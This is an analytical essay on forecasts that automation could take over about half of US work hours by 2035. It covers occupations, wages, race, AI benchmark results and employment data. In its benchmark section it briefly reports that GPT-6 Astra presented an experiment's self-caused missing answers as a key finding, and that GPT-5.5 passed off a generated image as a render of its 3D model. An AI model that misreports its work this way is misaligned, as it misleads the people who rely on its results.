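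According to Gioino, lower-wage workers are now 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to need a new occupation, down from as much as 14 times in the McKinsey Global Institute's 2023 study. The wage brackets may not match exactly, but one would expect the gap between the two groups to narrow if AI has begun to threaten some well-paid office jobs along with clerical ones.

An average of 770,000 people a year would have to change occupational group, which Catlin puts at 3.6 times the historical rate. That is 7.7 million people over ten years, or 70 percent of the 11 million. About 788,000 a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage, according to Gioino, but that surge was brief and this one would continue for a decade. Only one in seven of the workers has what MGI calls a direct pathway. Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, describes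 this as a move to a growing job with a strong overlap in skills, no pay cut and less than six months of training. Another 41 percent would need up to two years of retraining, and 45 percent face an "unpaved" pathway, with large skill gaps, lower pay or a need for additional credentials. A packager has about 52 percent of the skills needed for production fabrication and needs no credential, while a dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills a home health aide needs and would have to get a certificate. Employers ask for a credential in about 85 percent of growing jobs, but the law requires one in only 38 percent. In the other 47 percent it is the employer's preference, so companies could drop more than half of these requirements.

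## September 2026: The activities and occupations behind the hours

The packagers and dishwashers who would need new skills and credentials work in a few shrinking occupational groups, but the automated hours come from nearly every group, including some where the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) expects employment to grow.

Office and administrative support is the extreme case, with roughly 80 percent of its current hours automated by 2035, and it is the only group for which Estrada gives a percentage. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics classification that MGI uses, the group includes bank tellers, customer service representatives, dispatchers, mail sorters and mail carriers as well as secretaries and clerks.

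### How much each group adds to the total

Each group's contribution to the national figure is its share of all work hours times the automated share of its own hours. MGI also weighted occupations by size in its 2017 average.

Roughly 12 percent of US employees work in office and administrative support. If their hours are about average, the group contributes 0.12 × 80, or 9.6 percentage points. That is 17 percent of the national total if the total is 55 percent, or 19 percent if it is closer to half. The result isn't very sensitive to the size of the group, which would contribute 8.8 points with 11 percent of all hours and 10.4 points with 13 percent.

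Office workers account for about 10 of the 55 points, which is a lot for one group out of 22, but about 45 points would have to come from the other 88 percent of workers. To reach that, employers would have to automate about 52 percent of those workers' hours on average. If office jobs were no easier to automate than the rest, the national total would fall only from 55 to 52 percent, so the estimate depends mostly on other occupations.

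The total also limits how much the other large groups can contribute. The next table uses rounded employment shares. Its last column applies the 52 percent average to each group for illustration and is not an MGI estimate.

| Occupational group | Approximate share of US workers | Points if machines did all the work | Points at the 52 percent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation and logistics | 9% | 9 | 4.7 |
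| Retail and sales | 9% | 9 | 4.7 |
| Food preparation | 9% | 9 | 4.7 |
| Production | 6% | 6 | 3.1 |

Office and administrative support ranks first whatever the true percentages are, because no other group is big enough to overtake it. Even if transportation were fully automated, it would contribute only about nine points. The order of the next three groups depends on automated shares that could easily differ by ten points or more. Production is probably behind them, since its automated share would have to be 1.5 times theirs to make up for its smaller workforce.

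Restaurants and shops account for fewer hours than their job counts suggest because many of their employees work part-time. If food workers averaged 26 hours a week and all workers averaged 34, food workers' 9 percent of jobs would provide only about 7 percent of hours. If the same share of hours were automated in both fields, food preparation would then account for fewer automated hours than transportation, where full-time work is more common.

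If employers also automated 80 percent of the hours in all four groups in the table, these groups and office support, which together make up 45 percent of the workforce, would contribute 36 points. The other 19 points would have to come from everyone else, including managers, nurses, teachers, engineers and builders, and would require automating about 35 percent of their hours. Automation therefore can't absorb half of all US work hours unless machines also take over a good part of professional and caring jobs.

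### The activities that supply the hours

Occupational groups differ because their workers spend their time on different activities. The seven types of activity that MGI defined in 2017 can be roughly ranked. The table below gives the US ratings from that year and adds the increases MGI made to its worldwide estimates in 2023, after generative AI arrived. It covers technical automation potential, not adoption by 2035.

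| Type of activity | Share machines could do | Contribution to US work hours (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work in predictable settings | 82% | 14.7 |
| Processing data | 87% | 13.8 |
| Collecting data | 75% | 12.8 |
| Applying expertise | 52% | 7.3 |
| Dealing with customers, suppliers and others | 41% | 6.6 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 27% | 3.2 |
| Managing and developing people | 42% | 2.9 |
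| All activities | 61% | 61.3 |

Collecting and processing data make up about 27 of the 61 points. Predictable physical work ranks first by a small margin, but its rating is effectively the oldest, because MGI barely changed it in 2023. In their 2025 study of agents and robots, Yee and colleagues assigned robots only 13 points for all physical work, compared with about 18 in this table. Under their more cautious ratings, processing data would probably rank first.

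According to Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent of US*, an account of the 2025 study, jobs that involve drafting, processing information and routine reasoning are among the most exposed to automation. Robots are also becoming able to do more of the work in warehouses and with machines. Warehouse work suits robots better than plumbing does because a warehouse owner can keep the floor flat and the boxes the same size, while the pipes a plumber works on vary from house to house.

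Caring is harder to automate because it requires social and emotional skills, but it isn't one of MGI's seven types of activity. Most of it falls under dealing with others, along with much simpler exchanges such as taking a payment at a till, so the 41 percent figure for that type is probably too high for care.

These ratings allow a comparison of two hypothetical workers. An office clerk spends 40 percent of the week processing data, 30 percent collecting it, 20 percent dealing with customers and 10 percent sorting mail. Machines could do about 73 percent of that week. A home health aide spends 50 percent of the week on physical work such as helping someone out of a bath, 40 percent talking with patients and their families, and 10 percent on records, split evenly between collecting and processing data. Machines could do about 38 percent of the aide's week, even with the generous rating for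 dealing with people.

#### Whether office work could reach 80 percent

Current machines could automate at most 73 percent of the clerk's work, so employers could automate 80 percent of such work by 2035 only with better technology and very high adoption. If adoption starts in 2016 and follows the average of the illustrative fast and slow Bass curves, it reaches 81 percent by 2035. Office support could then reach 80 percent only if nearly all of its work had already been worth automating in 2016, and that was not the case.

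On the fast curve, adoption that starts in 2025 reaches 93 percent by 2035. To match the estimate for office support, machines would then need to be capable of about 86 percent of office work, not far above the share of the clerk's work they can do today. The estimate therefore makes sense if MGI assumed a speed close to its fast limit.

That speed is plausible for desk work, where general-purpose software can spread quickly. But the group also includes mail carriers, and installing software can't replace a delivery round. If carriers and sorters are slower to automate, the desk jobs must end up above 80 percent for the group to average 80 percent.

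Estrada's wording, "potentially automated by 2035", could also mean that the 80 percent is what machines will be able to do by then, with adoption somewhat behind. At the average adoption speed for work that was worth automating in 2016, about 65 percent would be automated, and office support would contribute 7.8 points instead of 9.6. It would probably still be the largest contributor, because another group with a 9 percent share would have to be 87 percent automated to overtake it.

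### Where hours and jobs diverge

Gioino lists office and administrative support, retail, and transportation as the main areas of decline, and healthcare, construction and management as the main areas of growth. The automated share alone can't explain this division, because the number of jobs also depends on the displaced share and on new demand:

Change in jobs = growth in demand for the work − (automated share × displaced share)

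Across the whole economy, about 38 percent of automated hours are displaced, and new demand equals about 24 percent of today's jobs. At those rates, office support, with 80 percent of its hours automated, would lose about 30 percent of its jobs (80 × 0.38) and gain 24 percent, for a net decline of only 6 percent. MGI expects the largest job losses in this group, so it must also assume that machines replace more people there than elsewhere, that demand grows more slowly, or both.

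Both assumptions are reasonable. Much office work meets McKinsey's criteria for displacement because it is standardized and easy to check. Demand may grow without creating many office jobs, because software that processes a thousand invoices can process two thousand at little extra cost.

Demand for postal mail sorters and processors could fall even further, by more than 50 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to EconoTimes. At the average displaced share, automating all of their work would reduce demand by only 38 percent. Either machines replace sorters at a much higher rate than average, or the post office has less mail to sort. Americans have been sending fewer letters for years, so some of the decline would probably happen without any new AI.

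#### Managers and lawyers

Managers and lawyers also do many tasks that machines can help with, such as summarizing documents, preparing budgets and drafting contracts. According to Estrada, MGI expects AI to help people in these fields more often than it replaces them, because their work requires judgment, coordination and accountability.

In an invented example, software takes over 40 percent of the hours of a company's 100 managers, but only a fifth of that time reduces the number of managers the company needs. Demand therefore falls by eight. If the company's growth creates work for 15 more managers, it ends up with 107. Software also takes over 80 percent of the hours of the company's 100 billing clerks, and half of that time reduces the number of clerks needed, so demand falls by 40. If growth creates work for 15 more clerks, the company ends up with 75.

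Judgment matters because an employer can't easily check some of the software's answers. A supervisor can compare a billing clerk's invoice with the order in seconds, but a manager who closes a branch may not know for two years whether it was a mistake, and by then it is expensive to undo. Someone who gathers the facts with AI still has to weigh them and persuade others to accept the decision.

Accountability protects jobs less than it seems to. A client may insist that a lawyer take responsibility for every contract, but the lawyer can still spend less time on each one. If AI lets a lawyer approve ten contracts a day instead of four, a firm needs two and a half times as many contracts to keep all its lawyers busy. Many people and small companies now go without legal advice, so lower prices might bring in that much business, but this isn't certain.

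The effects could also differ within a profession. Workplace Insight reports that hiring has already slowed in areas including paralegal work, administrative work and some programming. Paralegals and lawyers belong to the same occupational group, so a good forecast for the group could hide job losses among paralegals.

According to EconoTimes, much of the 21 percent of hours that employers could do without is routine work in entry-level jobs. Suppose a law firm has ten junior and five senior lawyers, and AI takes over much of the juniors' research. If the firm ends up with six juniors and ten seniors, it employs 16 lawyers instead of 15, but it has fewer openings for graduates and fewer juniors to promote later.

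#### Factories, kitchens and shops

Catlin names production fabrication as an occupation likely to grow, even though production involves predictable physical work, which has a high automation rating. Fabricators need mechanical assembly, drilling and fine motor skills, which are harder to automate than moving boxes. Factories have also been buying machines for generations, and MGI's percentages cover only the hours that people still work, so they exclude jobs that robots took over decades ago.

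In food preparation, low pay and irregular work hold back adoption. A person hired to wash dishes rinses plates of many shapes, clears the sink and takes out the trash, so a machine that only washes still leaves someone else to do the other tasks. A large hotel may have enough dishes to justify an expensive robot. A small restaurant probably doesn't, even if the robot works equally well in both kitchens.

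In retail, by contrast, an employer can often hand part of the work to the customer. At a self-service checkout, customers scan the goods themselves, so the shop needs fewer cashiers. Online shopping removes the checkout and moves some of the work to warehouses, where robots can work in more predictable conditions. The number of retail jobs can therefore fall even if advising customers is never automated.

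### Who loses hours and who loses jobs

The most automatable work pays roughly average wages overall. It accounts for about 40 percent of total US wages, roughly equal to its share of workers, according to the 2025 study as quoted in Robotics and Automation News (2025). The fields involved include education, healthcare, business and law.

By contrast, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the bottom two wage quintiles, the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs. If 70 percent of the decline is in this group, one of these jobs is about 3.5 times as likely to be part of the decline as a higher-paid job.

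About 60 percent of growing employment could be in the top two quintiles. That is good news for the average worker but of limited use to a cashier who can't afford to train for one of those jobs. Catlin points out that even short courses can be too expensive because people give up wages to attend. A parent with few savings may sensibly turn down training that would pay off over ten years if it means several months without income.

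Some growing jobs pay little, too. Catlin reports that 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two wage quintiles. The urban scholar Richard Florida is more optimistic. He told Gioino that he expects many displaced service workers to move into wellness work, from fitness to dermatology, and thinks some of the old service jobs will become much better paid. McKinsey's figure for healthcare support, which reflects current wages, gives little reason to expect the same for home health aides.

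Low-paid workers are more likely to need a new occupation and less likely to have an easy way into one. In her November article, Gioino reports that about 10 percent of those earning less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway to a growing job, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. Lower-wage workers are also 7.6 times as likely to need a new occupation. If that figure compares the same wage brackets, they are more than 11 times as likely to need one and have no direct pathway (7.6 × 90 / 60).

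Women may also face more of these moves than men. In 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that women were 1.5 times as likely to need a new occupation by 2030. They hold most clerical jobs, which accounted for some of the largest losses in that forecast as well.

### Differences by race

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility's November report projects that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035. Across all workers, about 7 percent would need to switch. If Asian and other workers have the same risk as White workers, the shares are roughly 6.6 percent for White workers and 7.9 percent for Black and Latino workers, a difference of a little over one worker per hundred.

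With 55 percent of hours automated in every racial group, the published figures make it possible to separate the work that disappears from the new demand:

| Workers | Displaced share of automated hours | Share of today's hours displaced | Projected change in total hours | Implied new demand, as a share of today's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 41% | 22.6% | +1.4% | 24.0% |
| Black | 40% | 22.0% | +2.1% | 24.1% |
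| White | 37% | 20.4% | +3.4% | 23.8% |
| Asian | 36% | 19.8% | +5.8% | 25.6% |

The implied new demand is almost the same for Latino, Black and White workers, and the small differences could come from rounding. Displacement therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in their projected hours. Asian workers have the lowest displacement and hold jobs for which demand grows faster. Like the projection, the calculation keeps everyone in the kinds of jobs they hold today, so it can't show what would happen if more Latino workers moved into healthcare or management.

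Physical work takes up 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 26 percent of White workers' hours. The main difference, though, is that Black and Latino workers spend more of their time on standardized, low-risk tasks, whether at a desk or in a warehouse. McKinsey partner Duwain Pinder told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work".

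A two-point difference in displaced hours can still cause a larger difference in career changes, because workers have to leave an occupation only when it shrinks overall. Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations with the steepest projected declines. They make up 37 percent of postal mail sorters and processors, about three times their share of the workforce.

White workers are also better placed to benefit from new investment. According to Gioino, McKinsey finds them 30 to 50 percent more likely than Black and Latino workers to work in the fields where it expects capital, jobs and wealth to concentrate over the next two decades. These include AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology. The hours in the table don't capture that advantage, because someone who owns shares in a robotics company can gain wealth without working more hours.

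### Rural workers

McKinsey expects automation to take over a similar share of hours in rural and urban areas, although rural jobs are more physical. According to EconoTimes, physical work takes up 34 percent of rural workers' hours and 28 percent of urban workers'. Rural workers also hold 28 percent of postal mail carrier and dishwasher jobs.

Robots may reach these jobs later than software reaches an urban office, because robots need more capital and infrastructure. A delivery robot in a city can serve hundreds of homes from one depot, but on a rural route it would spend most of its time driving between houses, so each delivery would cost more.

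That delay would protect some jobs for a while, but rural workers who lose theirs may have fewer alternatives nearby. Gioino reports that about 76 percent of growing jobs can't be done remotely, including those in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers. A mail carrier whose route disappears may be able to work in a hospital but still have to choose between a long commute, a move and a job that pays less.

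## Late 2026: Checking the estimate against measured AI use and other forecasts

US statistical agencies don't count automated hours, so no official figure can be compared with MGI's estimate that automation could absorb half of work hours by 2035. The evidence available in late 2026 is indirect and comes from surveys of AI use, tests of AI on paid work, and employment data. Economists using other methods have also made forecasts for the same decade, some far lower than MGI's.

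### AI use at work in 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. These shares count every business equally, regardless of how many people it employs or how much it uses AI. A firm that drafts one newsletter a month with a chatbot counts the same as one whose software answers most of its calls.

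Surveys of employees avoid the problem of firm size. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Daily use can mean very different amounts of work. If AI did two hours of the work in each daily user's eight-hour day, that would be 4 percent of all work hours, but if it saved each of them ten minutes a day, it would be about 0.3 percent.

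An employee survey also misses automation that no employee uses. When software handles a customer's call from start to finish, MGI would count the whole call as automated, but no employee would report using AI for it.

In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not risen. This is weak evidence against MGI's estimate of hours, because MGI expects employers to find other uses for most of the time that machines free. A company that does so may see little change in its costs, while one that needed far fewer people would probably notice an effect on profit.

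The measure closest to MGI's comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ask a national sample of workers how long they use generative AI. In August 2025, workers used it during 5.7 percent of all work hours, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. A person is still working during those hours, so the time saved is a better match for the automated hours MGI estimates. Workers estimated that generative AI saved them about 1.6 percent of all work hours. That figure covers only generative AI, whereas MGI also counts payroll programs and warehouse robots.

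#### Whether low use in 2026 rules out half by 2035

Adoption along an S-curve always starts slowly, so an early figure near 2 percent does not rule out reaching 50 percent by 2035. The next table shows the adoption to expect if machines could do 60 percent of today's work and employers began adopting all of that automation in 2025. It uses the illustrative curves that reach half adoption in about five and 16 years.

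| Year | Hours automated, fast curve | Hours automated, slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | Less than 1% |
| 2027 | 7% | 1% |
| 2028 | 13% | 2% |
| 2030 | 29% | 5% |
| 2035 | 56% | 13% |

The fast path ends close to MGI's estimate, and the slow path ends at less than a quarter of it. In 2026 the two are only about two percentage points apart, and workers' guesses about their own time are too imprecise to distinguish them. By 2028 the gap is 11 points, so repeating the same survey could help show which path is more accurate.

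Even then, a low figure would not disprove the estimate. If automation had reached only 3 percent of work hours in 2028, employers who followed the fast curve from that point would still reach 49 percent by 2035. The estimate would become seriously doubtful only if the figure stayed that low until about 2030.

### Tests on paid work

How companies use AI today depends partly on what it could do a year or two ago, when they were deciding what to buy. Tests of newer models are an earlier sign of what employers could automate next.

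The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The index includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, data analysis and video animation, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI. The average project represents about 25 hours of professional work worth about $580. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

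| Results published | Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at the index's release | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index and reported the first result. The mid-2026 results are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) relays the November scores from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

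Some of the increase came from a better test setup rather than from the models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The gain is still real, because an employer could use the same setup.

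Hinchcliffe estimates that the score has historically doubled about every three months and warns against extending that pace to 2030. The score can double only once more without passing 100 percent.

#### Projects and activities

MGI rated single activities when it assigned 44 percent of all US work hours to agents on the basis of 2024 technology. A long project counts as a success on the index only if every part of it is good enough, so Fable 5's 15.8 percent does not necessarily conflict with MGI's figure.

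Suppose each project has ten equally difficult steps, and one bad step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 69 percent of the time will complete about 2.5 percent of projects. At 83 percent per step it completes about 16 percent, and at 92 percent it completes more than 40 percent. Moderate progress on single activities can therefore greatly increase the share of projects completed, and a low project score is compatible with a high rating for activities.

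A model's success rate also affects whether automation is worth buying. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt cost that much and 15.8 percent succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the average freelancer's fee of $580. At a success rate of 41.3 percent and the same budget, the cost would drop to about $360, so a higher success rate alone could make the model cheaper than a freelancer.

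Neither sum includes paying someone to check which results are good. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that job too, using an AI judge it had calibrated on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice that.

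The length of a project was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI models. They could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. This supports MGI's method, which rates an activity by the abilities it requires rather than how long it takes.

#### Office work

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that even tests built from paid work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. They expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but don't think a high score would mean AI could take over a whole digital profession. An accountant, for example, has to find out what the client needs, chase missing documents and remember what happened last year before there is a well-defined task to hand over.

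Results can vary greatly with the form of the test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a set of professional tasks on which 2025 AI systems matched or outperformed up to 47 percent of industry professionals. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 percent of the index's projects.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. The work on every task would still have had to be revised or rejected.

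One failure shows why 65 percent is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so someone at Epoch would have had to check the experiment's setup as well as the write-up.

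Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. MGI expects automation to proceed this way, one activity at a time within jobs that continue to exist.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next generation of models and found that none of the six tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent of the freelance projects, but this large improvement on commissioned work did not make it a substitute for an employee.

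Two other tests from 2026 produced even lower scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on a test in which models had to work through weeks of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 did best but met all the criteria on only 3 percent of tasks. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* describes a University of California, Berkeley, test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Every model tested, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. These scores are probably out of date, because the next Fable models did much better on freelance projects. But they suggest that scattered information and long assignments were still serious obstacles in mid-2026.

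### Whether MGI's 2024 ratings now look low

The ratings predate every model in these tests and probably understate, by a few percentage points, the share of work hours that agents could automate. Under the ratings, 21 percentage points of nonphysical work stays with people, about 15 of them because the work requires social and emotional skills.

The new tests are relevant mainly to the other six percentage points. If machines could now do all the work those points represent, the figure for agents would rise from 44 to 50 percent and the total from 57 to 63 percent. A higher estimate would require evidence that AI can calm a patient or notice that a pupil is confused. Freelance projects don't provide that evidence, because the client sends a brief and gets back a file.

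The case for raising the robots' 13 points is weaker. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. According to Hinchcliffe, Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model, scored 64.9 percent on a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But simulated tasks don't show how well a robot would cope with unexpected grease on a cup or wear on its grippers.

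MGI counts laboratory demonstrations, so a similar score with physical robot arms could justify a higher rating. Progress in simulation makes robots' weak fine motor control look less permanent, but it doesn't yet show how many more work hours robots could take over.

Higher ratings would make the 2035 estimate easier to reach. If machines could do 63 percent of work, employers would need to automate 87 percent of that work to reach 55 percent of hours, compared with 96 percent under the published ratings.

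### Employment so far

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University looked for AI's effects on jobs in monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They compared employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, separately for younger and older workers. The November 2025 version of their study covered payrolls through September. After adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the highly exposed occupations relative to the others.

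In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used data through June, the gap had widened to 19 percent. The gap compares one group's employment with another's. Suppose employers had 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs before generative AI spread. If the second group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap means the first shrank to 89. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

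Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, and little came from more of them leaving. Employment fell mainly where people use AI as a substitute for human work, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly as a complement. MGI draws a similar line between displaced and augmented hours, so the pattern supports that distinction, but it can't confirm MGI's assumption that about 38 percent of automated hours are displaced.

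The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

#### A study that found little effect

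In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They examined June, July and August 2026, reasoning that graduates look for work in summer and that 2026 might be the first year when workplaces used enough AI to affect graduates.

Fairlie and Wu compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates and among young people without a degree. If unemployment rose by one percentage point for both recent and older graduates, for instance, the cause would probably be something that affected both groups. They found no spike compared with earlier summers and no significant rise relative to either group. When they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, the rate was nearly two percentage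 points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but she still counts as employed. The household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment could be too small to detect. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to jobs that people can do remotely, but either software or workers in other countries could take over such jobs.

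#### What MGI's forecast would look like in the data

MGI expects more jobs to appear than disappear, so neither study contradicts it, and national employment could look healthy throughout the decade. A better test is whether employment falls in the groups where MGI expects decline, especially office and administrative support, after adjusting for overall economic growth.

The gap among young workers is also small on a national scale. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of US jobs and four in ten of them work in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall in those occupations equals about 0.6 percent of all jobs. In MGI's estimate, displaced hours reach 21 percent by 2035. To match that, employers would have to cut back much more widely than they have so far.

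There are also signs of new demand. In *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits MGI's expectation that AI will create work, but the study covers projects that clients post, so it doesn't count those they now do themselves with AI.

### Why other forecasts differ

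The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would affect less than 5 percent of tasks within ten years. He started from research on which tasks AI could perform or speed up considerably, and put their share at about 20 percent of the US economy, weighted by wages. He then took from a study of computer vision the finding that automation would be profitable for only 23 percent of the exposed work:

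Share of tasks affected = 0.199 × 0.23 = about 4.6 percent

MGI's 55 percent is 12 times as high. If machines could do about 80 percent of all work by the early 2030s, as in the earlier illustration of what it would take to reach half, the difference breaks down as follows:

| | Acemoglu | MGI, illustrative breakdown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work machines could do | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Share of that work automated in ten years | 23% | 69% | 3 |
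| Share of all work automated | 4.6% | 55% | 12 |

The larger ratio comes from differences in what counts as automation. Acemoglu considered recent AI, mainly for mental tasks, and assumed its abilities would stay roughly at their early-2020s level. MGI includes robots and conventional software and expects machines to keep improving. Acemoglu's 20 percent figure now looks too low because it allows for little of the progress seen in the 2026 tests.

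Acemoglu's 23 percent may also be too low for language models. A factory that wants a camera to spot cracked tiles may need a system trained on its own tiles, and few factories have enough tiles to justify the cost. A general-purpose language model needs much less adaptation for each new use. Still, MGI's estimate requires employers to adopt more than two-thirds of a growing set of possible uses in a decade, which is quick by historical standards. The result reaches half of all work only if both of Acemoglu's numbers are replaced with MGI's, since replacing only the first gives 18 percent and replacing only the second gives 14 percent.

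#### How much time AI saves on each task

Acemoglu lowered his estimate a second time when he converted the share of tasks affected into a productivity gain. Experiments suggested that AI assistants cut labor costs by an average of 27 percent on the tasks they helped with. Labor accounts for only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on those tasks was smaller, and he arrived at a productivity gain of only about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

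MGI, by contrast, counts all of an activity's hours once an employer automates it. If machines saved only 27 percent of the time on the activities that make up MGI's 55 percent, they would remove about 15 percent of all hours from people's workload. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a person remains involved. Epoch's test supports the lower figure for most of today's office work, because its staff would still have had to correct every task. The basic chart is an example of what MGI has in mind for 2035.

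The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a newer estimate in September 2025 that is also well below what MGI's figures imply. It projected that generative AI would raise US productivity and output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by nearly 3 percent by 2055. The group estimated that AI could substantially affect about 40 percent of the economy, twice Acemoglu's share. The projected gain is small mainly because the group assumed that AI would save about a quarter of labor costs at first and that the saving would grow only gradually.

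MGI's figures imply that automation would raise productivity by 1.9 to 4.4 percent a year, and the lower figure is about the usual growth rate from all causes. Penn Wharton's projection counts only growth above the normal rate and excludes older technology and robots, so the two estimates are closer at the low end than they look, but they differ greatly at the high end.

#### A faster forecast

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His company sells AI, but he could also watch the technology develop before the public did.

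His forecast is faster than MGI's. It sets a date around 2030, when MGI's 2023 midpoint scenario had automation taking over about 30 percent of US work hours. It also requires employers to cut a larger share of the time that automation frees. At MGI's average rate of displacement, automating every hour of entry-level office work would reduce demand for it by only 38 percent. Even if machines took over 80 percent of the hours, employers would have to cut 62.5 percent of the freed time, rather than use it for other work, to eliminate half of the jobs.

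The 19 percent employment gap for young workers is so far compatible with either forecast. It is well short of half, but it has widened steadily since 2025. MGI also expects much of the displacement to be in routine entry-level work, so the forecasts differ mainly on the size and timing of the losses.

### Criticism of the 2026 report

In October, Neely, who advises companies from Sydney, mildly criticized the use of net figures. He argued that they reassure company boards because they balance, but workers still have to live through the months between losing one job and qualifying for another. He also noted that the percentages come from a model and depend on assumptions about adoption, and he would not apply them to Australia.

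Ramírez and colleagues had largely conceded the first point in the report. They call a count of jobs "an insufficient measure" of a technology's impact and turn to the routes between occupations. Neely's caution about Australia is sound, since different wages and employment rules could affect when employers there automate. Neither objection challenges the estimate that machines could take over half of US work hours.

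In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) don't discuss the MGI report, but their criticism of AI tests bears more directly on its method. They object to tests that choose fields of work from O*NET or by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their own test of 206 tasks concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and law, where better answers are worth a lot of money.

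That is a reasonable choice for measuring the best AI models, but an estimate of national work hours has to include dishwashers and cashiers, even if their employers would pay little for an advanced model. MGI's adoption model compares cost with wages, so it doesn't automatically count an expensive product as adopted.

Cost matters most for long assignments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. A 300-word letter takes about 400 tokens, so if the model doesn't need to reason at length first, the letter costs less than two cents, which is cheaper than any typist. A freelance project that requires hours of work and repeated revision can cost over a hundred dollars, so the employer still has to consider how often the result will be usable.
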